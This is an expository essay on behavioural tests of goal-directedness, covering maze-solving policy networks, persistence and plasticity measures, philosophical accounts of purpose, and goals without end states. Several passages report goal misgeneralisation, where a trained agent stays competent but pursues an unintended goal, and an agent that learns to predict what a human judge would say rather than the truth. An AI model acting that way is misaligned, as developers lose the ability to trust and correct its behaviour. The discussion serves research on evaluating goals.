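# Behavioural tests for whether a learned agent pursues a goal

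## What a behavioural test of goal pursuit has to show

A behavioural test of goal pursuit is a way to judge from a system's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal and what that goal is. Biologists and philosophers developed the older tests for living things and self-regulating machines. AI researchers have since borrowed some of these tests and added others, because they now produce systems by training, which yields no written statement of what the finished system pursues. All these tests are meant to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing something about.

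Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to steer a mouse on a screen through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a version in which the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right during training. An observer who watched only mazes of that kind, and saw the mouse reach the cheese every time, could not tell whether the network was pursuing the cheese, pursuing the corner where the cheese had always been, or pursuing nothing and merely reacting to wall patterns in ways that happen to lead to the cheese in such mazes. More watching would not help, because all three explanations predict the same moves. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the same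 network steered the mouse to the cheese in some mazes, to the top right corner in others, and to neither in certain mazes.

### States, policies and rewards

A room of nine cells, arranged three by three, can illustrate the basic terms. An agent, the system that acts, starts in the bottom left cell, and an object stands in the top right. A state is one complete situation, here the agent's cell together with the object's cell. The state space is the set of all possible states, which number nine if the object never moves and eighty-one if it can stand in any cell. States do not have to be locations; in chess, a state is the arrangement of pieces plus whose turn it is. The actions in the room are up, down, left and right, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. A policy is the rule, which may involve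 chance, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

A reward function assigns a number to each state or step. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple one in their own, larger mazes: +1 for the move that reaches the object, which ends the attempt, and −0.1 for every other move, with a cut-off at 200 moves. In the nine-cell room the quickest route takes four moves and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A six-move route earns 0.5, and an agent that wanders until the cut-off without touching the object collects −20. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as an expected sum,

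V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, R the reward, and E an average over whatever chance there is in the policy and the surroundings. An optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible. There can be several: six different four-move routes cross the room, and a policy that takes any of them is optimal.

Shortest-path distance is the number of moves on the shortest open route, which can differ greatly from straight-line distance. If the middle cell of the right-hand column is blocked, an agent in the bottom right corner is two cells below the object but four moves away from it. Its best first move is to the left, which increases its straight-line distance from the object.

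A policy is optimal only with respect to some reward. An observer who does not know an agent's goal can express a candidate goal as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each a number. The observer can then work out the optimal policy for that function and compare it with what the agent does.

### Where the policies come from

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a picture of the maze, into a probability for each action. At first the network moves more or less at random. A training algorithm records the trajectories, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjusts the numbers so that those actions become more likely in similar states. It repeats this for 3 million steps per training stage in Brown and Young's mazes. The reward affects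 the network only by changing its numbers during training. Afterwards the network keeps turning pictures into moves, whether or not the reward is still being calculated. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying "what the agent should want" and leaving open how it acts, but "want" overstates what this procedure does.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe it as becoming an agent when it runs in a loop of planning, acting on its surroundings and observing the outcome. A program called the harness translates the model's text into actions and the results back into text, while other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. Developers also train the underlying models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers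 a program can check. The formal definition in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits such an agent's policy into two factors, one for the model and one for the scaffold. A new scaffold can therefore change the policy while the model stays the same, and a goal inferred from one set-up belongs, strictly speaking, to the combination of model and scaffold.

### Four claims in one phrase

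The claim that a program "is trying to get the cheese" could mean any of four things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

The remark may mean that developers trained the system on a certain objective. Training records are enough to establish that, without observing the system. Langosco and colleagues separate the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward that the finished agent appears to optimise. The two can differ, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a system can end up with a goal its developers did not intend. Developers may give it an objective that only approximates what they meant (goal misspecification), or the system may generalise wrongly from its training data (goal misgeneralisation).

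A goal is different from a function. The function of an artefact is the use its makers have for it, and the function of an organism's trait is roughly the effect for which natural selection kept it. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, to adapt an example from *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022). A behaviour can have both, and the two may differ. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of the day. Wright held that their goal is a constant level of light, which can be established with artificial lamps, and that the function is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha accepts the distinction but thinks the real benefit is more likely escape from predators. In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues set out to exhibit a failure, so the network fulfilled its function by missing the cheese.

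Behavioural tests directly address whether a system does what would bring about the goal across a range of circumstances. Reid and colleagues use "pursuing objectives" only in this sense, and add that it implies nothing about human-like understanding or intent.

Finally, the system may represent the goal internally, meaning that some state inside it stands for the goal and helps to steer it. Mini and colleagues found good evidence of this. One point in their network has 128 channels, each a small grid of numbers, and eleven of these tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those eleven with values from a different maze and looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The network's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the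 same place. Without examining the network's internals, they could only have guessed that it represented the goal, and such guesses have often been wrong. The *Portia* spider, for example, makes long detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appears to follow a plan. Okasha reports experiments that trace this behaviour to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view.

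Biologists faced these ambiguities before computer scientists did, and Okasha sorts their talk of goals by context. The mid-twentieth-century debate was about the apparent purposiveness of living processes, such as a salmon returning to its native stream, a body holding its temperature, or a tadpole turning into a frog. In that debate, a goal is an endpoint that the process reliably reaches. Researchers in animal cognition count behaviour as goal-directed only if it comes from a mental representation of the goal. This excludes an insect that flies towards a light, which most participants in the older debate would have counted. Evolutionary biologists speak of organisms as if they were agents trying to survive and reproduce. When they say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring raised instead, they are describing the behaviour's function in the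 language of agency.

So the three contexts correspond fairly well to the claims about behaviour, representation and function. Okasha doubts that the processes in the older debate share anything deeper than the impression they make on human observers, thinks it likely that some animals act on represented goals, and defends the evolutionary idiom as useful wherever an organism's traits all serve one end. An organism's traits do not always do so. For example, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass each evening, where a sheep may well eat it, while most of its other behaviour serves to keep it alive. Mini and colleagues' network shows a slight disunity of the same kind. Across about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose, three measurements of distance predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".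 This modest gain suggests that the layout of the maze partly determines which goal the network pursues. A test that allows only one goal per system would not detect this.

Okasha also raises a doubt about behavioural tests, because the same behaviour can fit many different goals. Okasha would rather define goal-directedness by inner factors, and considers an inner representation of the goal the most promising candidate. That definition may be right, but Okasha also insists, against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, that what makes something goal-directed is a separate question from how an observer can tell. Behaviour can therefore be evidence for a goal even if the goal consists in something internal.

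### Three errors

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back. The marble would therefore pass a test of goal pursuit that checks only whether a system reliably reaches one end state, and philosophers have long used it as an objection to such tests. Comparing a system's moves with the best possible moves can also lead an observer to see a goal where there is none. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a grid that contains a black hole in place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so every policy, including aimless wandering, is optimal for the goal of reaching the hole.

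A test can also miss a system that pursues its goal badly. A salmon whose native stream has dried up is still heading there, even though it never arrives. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success at a task arguably reveals more about capability, meaning what an agent can do when a task asks for nothing else, than about goal-directedness. False beliefs can also make an agent fail at a goal it is pursuing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through grids, drawn in text, to a goal square. They also trained a classifier to decode from the model's internal activity where it located itself, the goal and the walls. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded one. Some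 of those matches may be coincidence, because the decoded maps were blurry. Even so, an observer who scored the moves against the real grid alone would have attributed to lack of purpose many mistakes that were probably due to false beliefs about the grid.

The remaining error, naming the wrong goal, is the hardest to notice because the attribution works perfectly until conditions change. One example is saying that the mouse wants the cheese. Another is saying that a video-game agent wants a coin when it is running for the end of the level. The goal need not be a place. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and the two policies differ only on code that the engineer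 would misjudge. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. One can refine such questions without end, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, one instead measures the fit between a formal model and the system.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

A goal that merely fits an agent's behaviour may be enough for most people who ask about its goals, because they want to predict what it will do. A correct goal, together with some idea of what the agent can do, allows predictions about situations that nobody has tried, which a record of past behaviour does not cover. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes, one target at a time. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with a colour or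 shape that no agent had met in training. The training did not require the agents to choose consistently. Yet when the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, fitted on part of the data, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairings they had held back. Within those mazes, a short list of preferences could therefore summarise many separate observations, but the agents all shared one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, so the figure may not carry over to other systems.

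How much harm an agent can do when it fails in new surroundings depends on how it fails. Langosco and colleagues contrast an agent that loses its competence, which can only cause accidents, with one that stays competent but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The second agent can steer towards outcomes that the first would be unlikely to reach by accident.

For prediction, the refinements that worry Rajcic and Søgaard matter only when they change the expected behaviour. Whether the mouse is after this cheese or any cheese makes a difference only if a second piece will appear. A behavioural test therefore has to show that a candidate goal predicts better than its rivals in conditions where their predictions differ, and the observer has to think of the rivals first. That is manageable with animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding,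 fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations, and that an observer who knows the drive can work out what an animal believes from its actions. With language models, both the drives and the beliefs are uncertain, and in plain conversation a model's only actions are its assertions. The paper suggests that models which write and run software may be easier to study, because what they do can contradict what they say.

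## Persistence and plasticity: returning to course and starting from anywhere

A falcon hunting over a field heads for its prey from wherever it starts, and it changes its flight if the prey runs or a tree gets in the way. The older behavioural tests generalise from cases like this by checking for persistence, the tendency to move towards the goal again after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find a way to the goal from many different starting points. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, counts something as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated. A breeze too weak to blow the falcon off its line therefore doesn't test persistence. An observer can look for both properties without assuming anything about minds, which is a large part of their appeal.

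### From feedback to Nagel

The modern form of the idea came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and a goal.

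Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying any object through its inputs and outputs, without regard to its construction. They call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock runs regularly but has no such final condition, whereas a target-seeking torpedo does. They admit that this definition is vague and use negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next, to be more precise. They hold that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, although a snake striking at a frog probably gets none once the strike has begun.

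Feedback can also make a system miss its goal. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further on the other side and miss the light altogether. Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

Later writers set somewhat different requirements. According to *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), Sommerhoff (1950) required a system to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and Braithwaite (1953) required movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Nagel required both persistence and plasticity, and added that when a deviation changes some of the system's parts, other parts must respond in a way that corrects for it. In one standard example, the goal is a condition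 to maintain rather than a place to reach. The water content of mammalian blood stays at about 90 per cent because, when the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

These accounts have trouble with failure. If an observer may ascribe a goal only after watching similar systems reach it, the machine that always overshoots has no goal. The obvious fix is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances, but Tugby finds that the most obvious ways of formulating this either face counterexamples or become empty. This is a serious problem for a definition but less so for an experimenter, who can create many of those circumstances, for instance by slowing the light down and seeing whether the machine now hits it.

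### The trouble with marbles

A marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl and a pendulum in gusty wind both show persistence and plasticity. Nagel conceded that without some further condition "well nigh all processes" would be goal-directed, which would make the term useless. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, adds that a broken system would count as directed at whatever wrong state it now settles into. He also rejects the proposal that an equilibrium is a goal only if people take an interest in it, because undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom does not give the marble a goal.

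The 1943 classification by Rosenblueth and colleagues would exclude the marble. They call behaviour purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy, and a marble's energy comes from gravity or from whoever flicked it. But this requirement excludes too much, because they class a bird's soaring flight as passive for the same reason, and a soaring bird may well be on its way home.

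Nagel's own answer was that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent: within certain limits, each can have any value at a given moment, whatever the values of the others. In a simple pendulum, a law of nature ties the restoring force to the displacement. Nagel contrasts this with a steam engine fitted with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce its steam supply. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so no law of nature guarantees the connection between them, which depends on how this particular machine is built.

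Bedau tries out several readings of this condition on modified pendulums:

- If two independent variables are enough, a bob on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band independently of gravity.
- If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet qualifies.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum drops out, but so do the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood.
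- If the restoring forces must be independent of the deflecting ones, most real goal-directed systems drop out, because in a working system the two balance.

Nagel's final version exempts the balance that the system itself brings about. The governor passes this version, but so does the marble in a bowl, because the marble no longer returns to the bottom after someone has shattered the bowl or sliced off its sides. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

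Whether or not that conclusion is right, the pendulums seem to show that the independence condition doesn't separate goals from mere equilibria. The condition is also awkward to use in a behavioural test, because applying it requires identifying the system's parts and knowing which laws connect them.

### Fields and degrees

The biologist Daniel McShea accepts that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, which is the result Nagel wanted to avoid. In McShea's field theory, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the ball is only minimally goal-directed because it is so simple. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe a field as a physical structure that contains the guided thing and acts on it wherever it goes. For example, a sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by tracking the earth's magnetic field. The field can redirect the turtle wherever it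 starts and however far it wanders, which would explain both plasticity and persistence. The sloping bank of a lake is a field for rainwater. A field can also lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides, like the chemical gradients that direct cells in an embryo.

In this theory, mechanisms inside the turtle are necessary, but "it is always and only the field that directs". Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, trace the opposite view to Aristotle, who held that artefacts get their ends from a maker while natural things have a source of change within themselves. They think only the model for artefacts is legitimate, and they replace the maker's intentions with fields in general.

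This goes too far. Two turtles from different beaches can swim through the same stretch of magnetic field and head for different places, so something in each turtle must help determine where it goes. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, make a related objection using the worm *C. elegans*. Some harmful bacteria smell like the worm's food, and worms approach them. After a bad experience, worms learn to avoid the smell, so their response changes even though the bacteria are the same.

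Field theory is more convincing as advice to experimenters, who should look for the external structure that guides a behaviour and then block it. Dung beetles roll their balls of dung away from the pile in straight lines, which keeps them from circling back to rivals. When researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that hid the night sky, those beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept straight. The experiment showed that the Milky Way guides the beetles, but it did not by itself show that their goal is to get away from the pile.

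### Putting numbers on both properties

Lee and McShea also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and they give formulas for measuring it. Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R),

where G is the number of moves that bring the system closer to the goal, N is the number of all its moves, and R is the probability that a move made at random would bring it closer. R is a random baseline, the success that chance alone would produce. Subtracting it removes luck, and dividing by 1 − R sets the scale so that chance scores 0 and a system whose every move is good scores 1.

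The nine-cell room, with its object in the top right cell, shows why the baseline matters. Suppose two thirds of an agent's moves from the top middle cell are good. Only one of the three open moves there leads closer to the object, so R is 1/3 and P is 0.5. From the bottom middle cell, two of the three open moves lead closer, so R is 2/3. If two thirds of the agent's moves from that cell are also good, P is 0, because an agent moving at random would do as well. In the bottom left corner, both open moves are good, so R is 1 and P is undefined.

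Since conditions vary from place to place, an observer has to divide the space into regions and calculate P for each. The division also has to reflect the limits of the system's senses. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person searching a field for a pizza that nobody can smell from more than ten metres away. Averaging the moves inside and outside that distance would mix a search guided by smell with wandering that has no smell to guide it.

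The formula can be applied without disturbing the system. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance puts a system somewhere else, so it is enough to measure the system's tendency to approach the goal from any point. This allows them to use ordinary recordings, but it loses part of the original idea. A system that approached the goal steadily until someone pushed it, and then stopped approaching it, could still score well on its moves before the push.

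Their measure of plasticity is

Q = 1/S,

where S is the slope of a line relating the length of the path to the starting distance. If each additional metre of starting distance adds one metre to the path, S and Q are both 1. If it adds two metres, Q is 0.5. The comparison is with a perfectly direct traveller because arrival alone is weak evidence: on an unbounded line or plane, even a random walker eventually reaches the goal. Lee and McShea group runs by starting distance and fit the line to the median path length of each group, since a few very long paths would distort an average.

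Lee and McShea first applied both formulas to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. The bacteria alternate between straight runs and tumbles that turn them in a random direction, and their runs last longer when the concentration rises as they swim. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and counted a move towards the higher concentration as good. R was 0.5. In most parts of the channel P was around 0.04, so about 52 of every 100 moves went that way. Values at the two ends differed, probably because the recordings cut off some tracks there.

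The channel has no natural finishing point, so to measure plasticity they drew an arbitrary goal line at 300, on a scale from 0 (highest concentration) to 1,022 (lowest). They used only bacteria that started within 100 units of the line and reached it. A second line, at 100, gave a lower Q.

In the other demonstration, a person searched by touch for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person started each of 40 runs at the centre of a 17-by-9 grid and moved one finger along the grid lines. On average the person began to notice the heat at 3.92 grid units from the source, and P was clearly higher within that distance than beyond it. Between one and two units away, for example, 89 of 136 moves were good against a baseline of 0.379, so P was 0.44. Further out, P stayed above chance at most distances, probably because the person could see the edges of the plate and avoided searching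 the same places again. Little can be concluded from the values at the greatest distances, where the highest, 1, comes from only two moves.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Data for persistence | about 265,000 half-second moves | 917 moves in 40 runs |
| Random baseline (R) | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.52, depending on distance |
| Persistence (P) | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to 12 units |
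| Slope (S) | 1.401 for the line at 300; 1.994 for the line at 100 | 5.673 |
| Plasticity (Q) | 0.714 for the line at 300; 0.502 for the line at 100 | 0.176 |

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria combine low persistence with high plasticity and the person shows the reverse. In their thought experiment, someone who zigzags towards a goal, gaining a little with almost every move, has high persistence but takes a very long path. Someone else, who mostly fidgets at random in small movements but occasionally strides straight towards the goal, has low persistence and a fairly short path. The two people rank differently on P and Q because P counts a fidget and a stride as one move each, while Q depends on the distance covered.

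The thought experiment supports independence better than the data do. On a line with equal steps and completed runs, P and Q are equal. Someone who starts ten steps away and arrives after thirty has taken twenty steps toward the goal and ten away from it, so P is 2 × 20/30 − 1, or 0.33. The path is three times the starting distance, and if that ratio holds at every distance, Q is also 0.33. In the data, the person's Q of 0.176 lies within the range of that person's P values.

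The gap is real for the bacteria, but part of it may come from the selection of tracks. P covers every track of at least two seconds, whereas Q covers only those that reached the line. If bacteria ignored the chemical and swam straight, half of them up the channel and half down, their P would be 0. Their Q would be 1, because every one that reached the line would have taken the shortest path. Lee and McShea see no reason why leaving out the other tracks would bias the slope. However, a limited recording time removes long paths, and probably more of them among bacteria that start far away, which would flatten the slope and raise Q.

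The bacteria's plasticity scores in the table are up to four times the person's, but Lee and McShea reject the comparison because the set-ups were very different. The bacteria had a gradient to follow throughout the channel, while the person could feel nothing until the finger was about four units from the source, so much of the path was blind search. The grid lowers the person's score further. A source three units across and four units up is five units away in a straight line but takes at least seven steps to reach, so even a flawless searcher would have a Q of about 0.71. Lee and McShea leave correcting Q for the shape of the space to later work. A fair comparison across species would need set-ups that engage the abilities of both in similar ways, and they note that immersing a person in the bacteria's chemical would not do this. They suggest easier comparisons, such as one species in different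 gradients, two related species of migrating bird, or successive generations of a floor-sweeping robot.

To use the formulas, the observer must also know in advance where the goal is, where the boundaries are and what else affects the movement. The system must not change during the measurement, and the goal must be something it moves towards, which rules out a rabbit running from a fox. The formulas could in principle apply to other state spaces, if one can define what counts as closer to the goal.

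Above all, the formulas cannot identify a goal, because they measure movement towards whatever place the observer names. Two arbitrary lines across a channel both produced respectable values of Q. A marble that rolls straight to the bottom of its bowl and stays there would score 1 on both measures, well above the bacteria and the person. Lee and McShea accept that no score alone shows whether a system is goal-directed, and they offer the measures for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed.

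### Mistakes and stopping

Some recent accounts also require that the system be able to get something wrong, which a marble cannot do. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain why settling into a stable state is not enough. If a goal were only the state in which a system ends up, every system would reach its goal, including those that seem to fail, and the primary goal of every living thing would be to die.

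Hill and colleagues define goal-directed action by standards it can fail to meet. It has to happen when the organism needs it, and only then, start and stop at the right moment, have the right strength, and aim at the right thing. In blood clotting, one of their examples, the platelets that start a clot respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood, rather than to the wound itself. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a marker. The same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery can set off a clot where there is no injury, and the clot may block the artery.

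Stopping also depends on markers. Nutrients often take several hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Signals such as stomach stretching end the meal much sooner.

Markers are useful because experimenters can present them without the things they normally indicate. In one series of experiments, toads approached dummy rectangles that moved lengthwise, as worms do, although no food was present. This is good evidence about what triggers the approach, but the approach is a mistake only if toads are after food rather than long moving things. Hill and colleagues settle which goal toads have by starting from what an organism needs to survive. They likewise say that when an immune system attacks the body's own cells, its goal is still to destroy infection and it has misidentified the target. That is reasonable for an immune system, but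 an artificial system may have no survival needs to start from, and then a wrong target and a different goal can look the same. For example, the maze network that steered the mouse to the empty corner made a mistake only if its goal was the cheese.

Barandiaran and Rama require an action to relate to its goal from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it. During the action, the system must also be able to compensate for disturbances and to try another way if something blocks the first. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, but if a ridge runs around the side of the bowl, the marble comes to rest behind it and will not climb over it to reach the bottom.

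How an action ends matters most in their account. After success, the agent should stop and move on to something else. After failure, it should adjust its attempt, try other means or switch to another goal. (They call these renewed attempts "persistence", which is not what P measures.) Repetition can be evidence for or against goal pursuit. Knocking on a door several times is a sensible way to get an answer, but a faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme is not responding to the state of the clothes.

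Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that infants of about eight to twelve months make. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. In the early rounds, reaching for the toy and reaching for A were the same act, just as the cheese was in the corner when the maze network was trained. Barandiaran and Rama hold that the infant is still trying to get the toy and that a well-practised movement has interfered.

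One variation supports the part about movement. When experimenters carried infants to the other side of the table after the A rounds, which swapped left and right, the infants reached correctly for B because they kept reaching to the same side of their bodies. A correct reach can therefore come from habit rather than from tracking the toy. On Barandiaran and Rama's criteria, a more informative test would be whether an infant who finds nothing at A then looks elsewhere.

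As a definition, this is probably too strict for an observer who mainly wants to predict behaviour. Barandiaran and Rama doubt that a robot which halts when its task is done has succeeded from its own point of view, since it may only have reached the end of its instructions. But a homing torpedo does nothing after it explodes at its target, and people on the ship should still treat it as pursuing a goal. What an agent does after reaching its goal is still worth observing as additional evidence. The person's runs on the metal plate ended at the heat source, so neither P nor Q could measure what the person would have done next.

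## Goals that are not places: why end-state tests fail and what replaces them

Many of the older tests apply an end-state criterion, which counts behaviour as goal-directed if it converges on a particular final state. This works for a sea turtle swimming to a beach, because the beach stays in one place and an observer can see whether the turtle is getting closer and whether it arrives. It works poorly for goals such as winning a game, keeping a promise or staying out of debt, because none of them has a single final state that a system could approach.

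### Moving away to get closer

Even a goal with a single final state may lack a useful measure of distance. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) gives the example of a dog that has to move away from its goal for a while to get around a fence. Shortest-path distance accounts for such detours, but a puzzle has no physical path to measure.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to a target peg, one at a time, taking only the top disc from a peg and never putting a disc on a smaller one. The quickest solution takes seven moves. An observer might measure progress by counting the discs on the target peg, since there are none at the start and three at the end.

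| Move | Discs on the target peg afterwards | Legal moves that would have raised this count | Fewest moves still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small disc to target peg | 1 | 1 of 2 | 6 |
| 2. Middle disc to spare peg | 1 | 0 of 3 | 5 |
| 3. Small disc to spare peg | 0 | 0 of 3 | 4 |
| 4. Large disc to target peg | 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 5. Small disc to starting peg | 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 6. Middle disc to target peg | 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
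| 7. Small disc to target peg | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 |

Only four of the seven moves are good by disc count. The chance rates in the third column average 2.5/7, so Lee and McShea's persistence formula gives (4/7 − 2.5/7)/(1 − 2.5/7), or 1/3. All seven moves are good by the number of moves still needed. Exactly one legal move in each position shortens the solution, so the chance rate happens to average 2.5/7 again, and persistence is 1. The behaviour and the baseline are the same in both calculations, so the scores differ only because progress is measured differently.

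The disc count also does not distinguish the solver from an agent that makes no progress. Suppose an agent moves the small disc to the target peg and back forever. Half its moves raise the count and the chance rate averages 1/4, so its persistence by disc count is 1/3, the same as the solver's. Measured by the number of moves still needed, its persistence is only 1/7. An agent that never lowered the disc count would not solve the puzzle either, because after the first move it could only shift the middle disc back and forth.

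### Success with no single final state

A chess program can win in an enormous number of final positions, so an observer who looked for one position that ends all its games would not find it. The observer can instead check whether each game ends in any of the positions that the rules define as checkmate. But a position's resemblance to a checkmate is a poor guide to progress. If a single pawn is one square away from where a checkmate needs it, the king may escape and the attacker may lose.

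Other goals concern an agent's whole history, not just its final state. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes someone who walks to a park and would like to get coffee on the way. Every route ends in the park, but only some pass a café. Similarly, a letter may be handed over in the same condition whether the person carrying it kept a promise not to read it or steamed it open and resealed it.

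Testing the parts of such a goal separately does not help much. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that wants one large piece of cheese and two small ones. Averaging the best route through one small piece with the best route through the other may take the rat straight to the large piece without reaching either small one. The best route for the combined goal also differs from the best route for either part, so an observer who tests for one part alone will count useful moves as mistakes. For example, an observer who tests only whether the walker is trying to reach the park will count the detour to the café as a mistake.

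Some goals have no end state. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the example of a person working to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit at which to settle. A rabbit that has escaped a fox has not reached a final state either, and may have to run again a minute later. When the goal is to maintain a condition, a system already in that condition may stay there by doing nothing. For example, a room at 20 °C is weak evidence of a working thermostat if it is also 20 °C outside.

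Finally, the object of the goal may be missing. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouch fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared does not settle which goal it has. Even if the cat had been waiting for a mouse, its owner might put down salmon just then and distract it. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if there were one, although it is not crouching for cream.

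Another of Tugby's examples, from Ehring (1984), is a bird of prey that systematically misses and generally wounds its victims instead of killing them. Judging by how its attacks end, its goal would be to wound. Requiring the behaviour to reach the goal only when no obstacle gets in the way does not fix the test, because nobody can list every possible obstacle, and defining an obstacle as whatever prevents success makes the condition trivially true of any goal. An experimenter can still block the mousehole and see whether the cat leaves, or offer the bird slower prey and see whether it now kills.

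### Counting what remains

The last column of the Hanoi table generalises to many other goals. Let C(s) be the smallest expected cost of completing the goal from state s. Then

C(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + E C(s′)],

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a, s′ is the state that follows, E averages over chance, and C is 0 once the goal is complete. In the Tower of Hanoi every move costs 1, so C is the fewest moves still needed. The expected loss from an action is c(s, a) + E C(s′) − C(s), which is 0 for the best action and positive for any worse one.

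This also covers goals without an end. For the rabbit, the cost can be 1 if the fox catches it and 0 otherwise, so C is the lowest probability of capture that any way of running can achieve. For a thermostat, the cost can be the number of minutes per day that the room is outside the right temperature range. For a promise, the state has to include whether the agent has already broken it. Expected loss also separates choice from luck. If the rabbit takes the best available turn and then slips on wet grass, the slip leaves it in a worse state, but its choice added no expected loss.

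This method requires the observer to specify the goal and know the rules of the world before measuring anything. The three-disk Tower of Hanoi has only 27 legal arrangements, so the calculation is easy. Chess has too many positions for an exact calculation, except near the end of a game when few pieces remain. If the goal is to get rich, nobody knows the rules well enough, and the observer must also choose a deadline. Any approximation introduces the observer's own errors. For example, if an agent knows a shorter route than the observer does, its best moves may look like mistakes.

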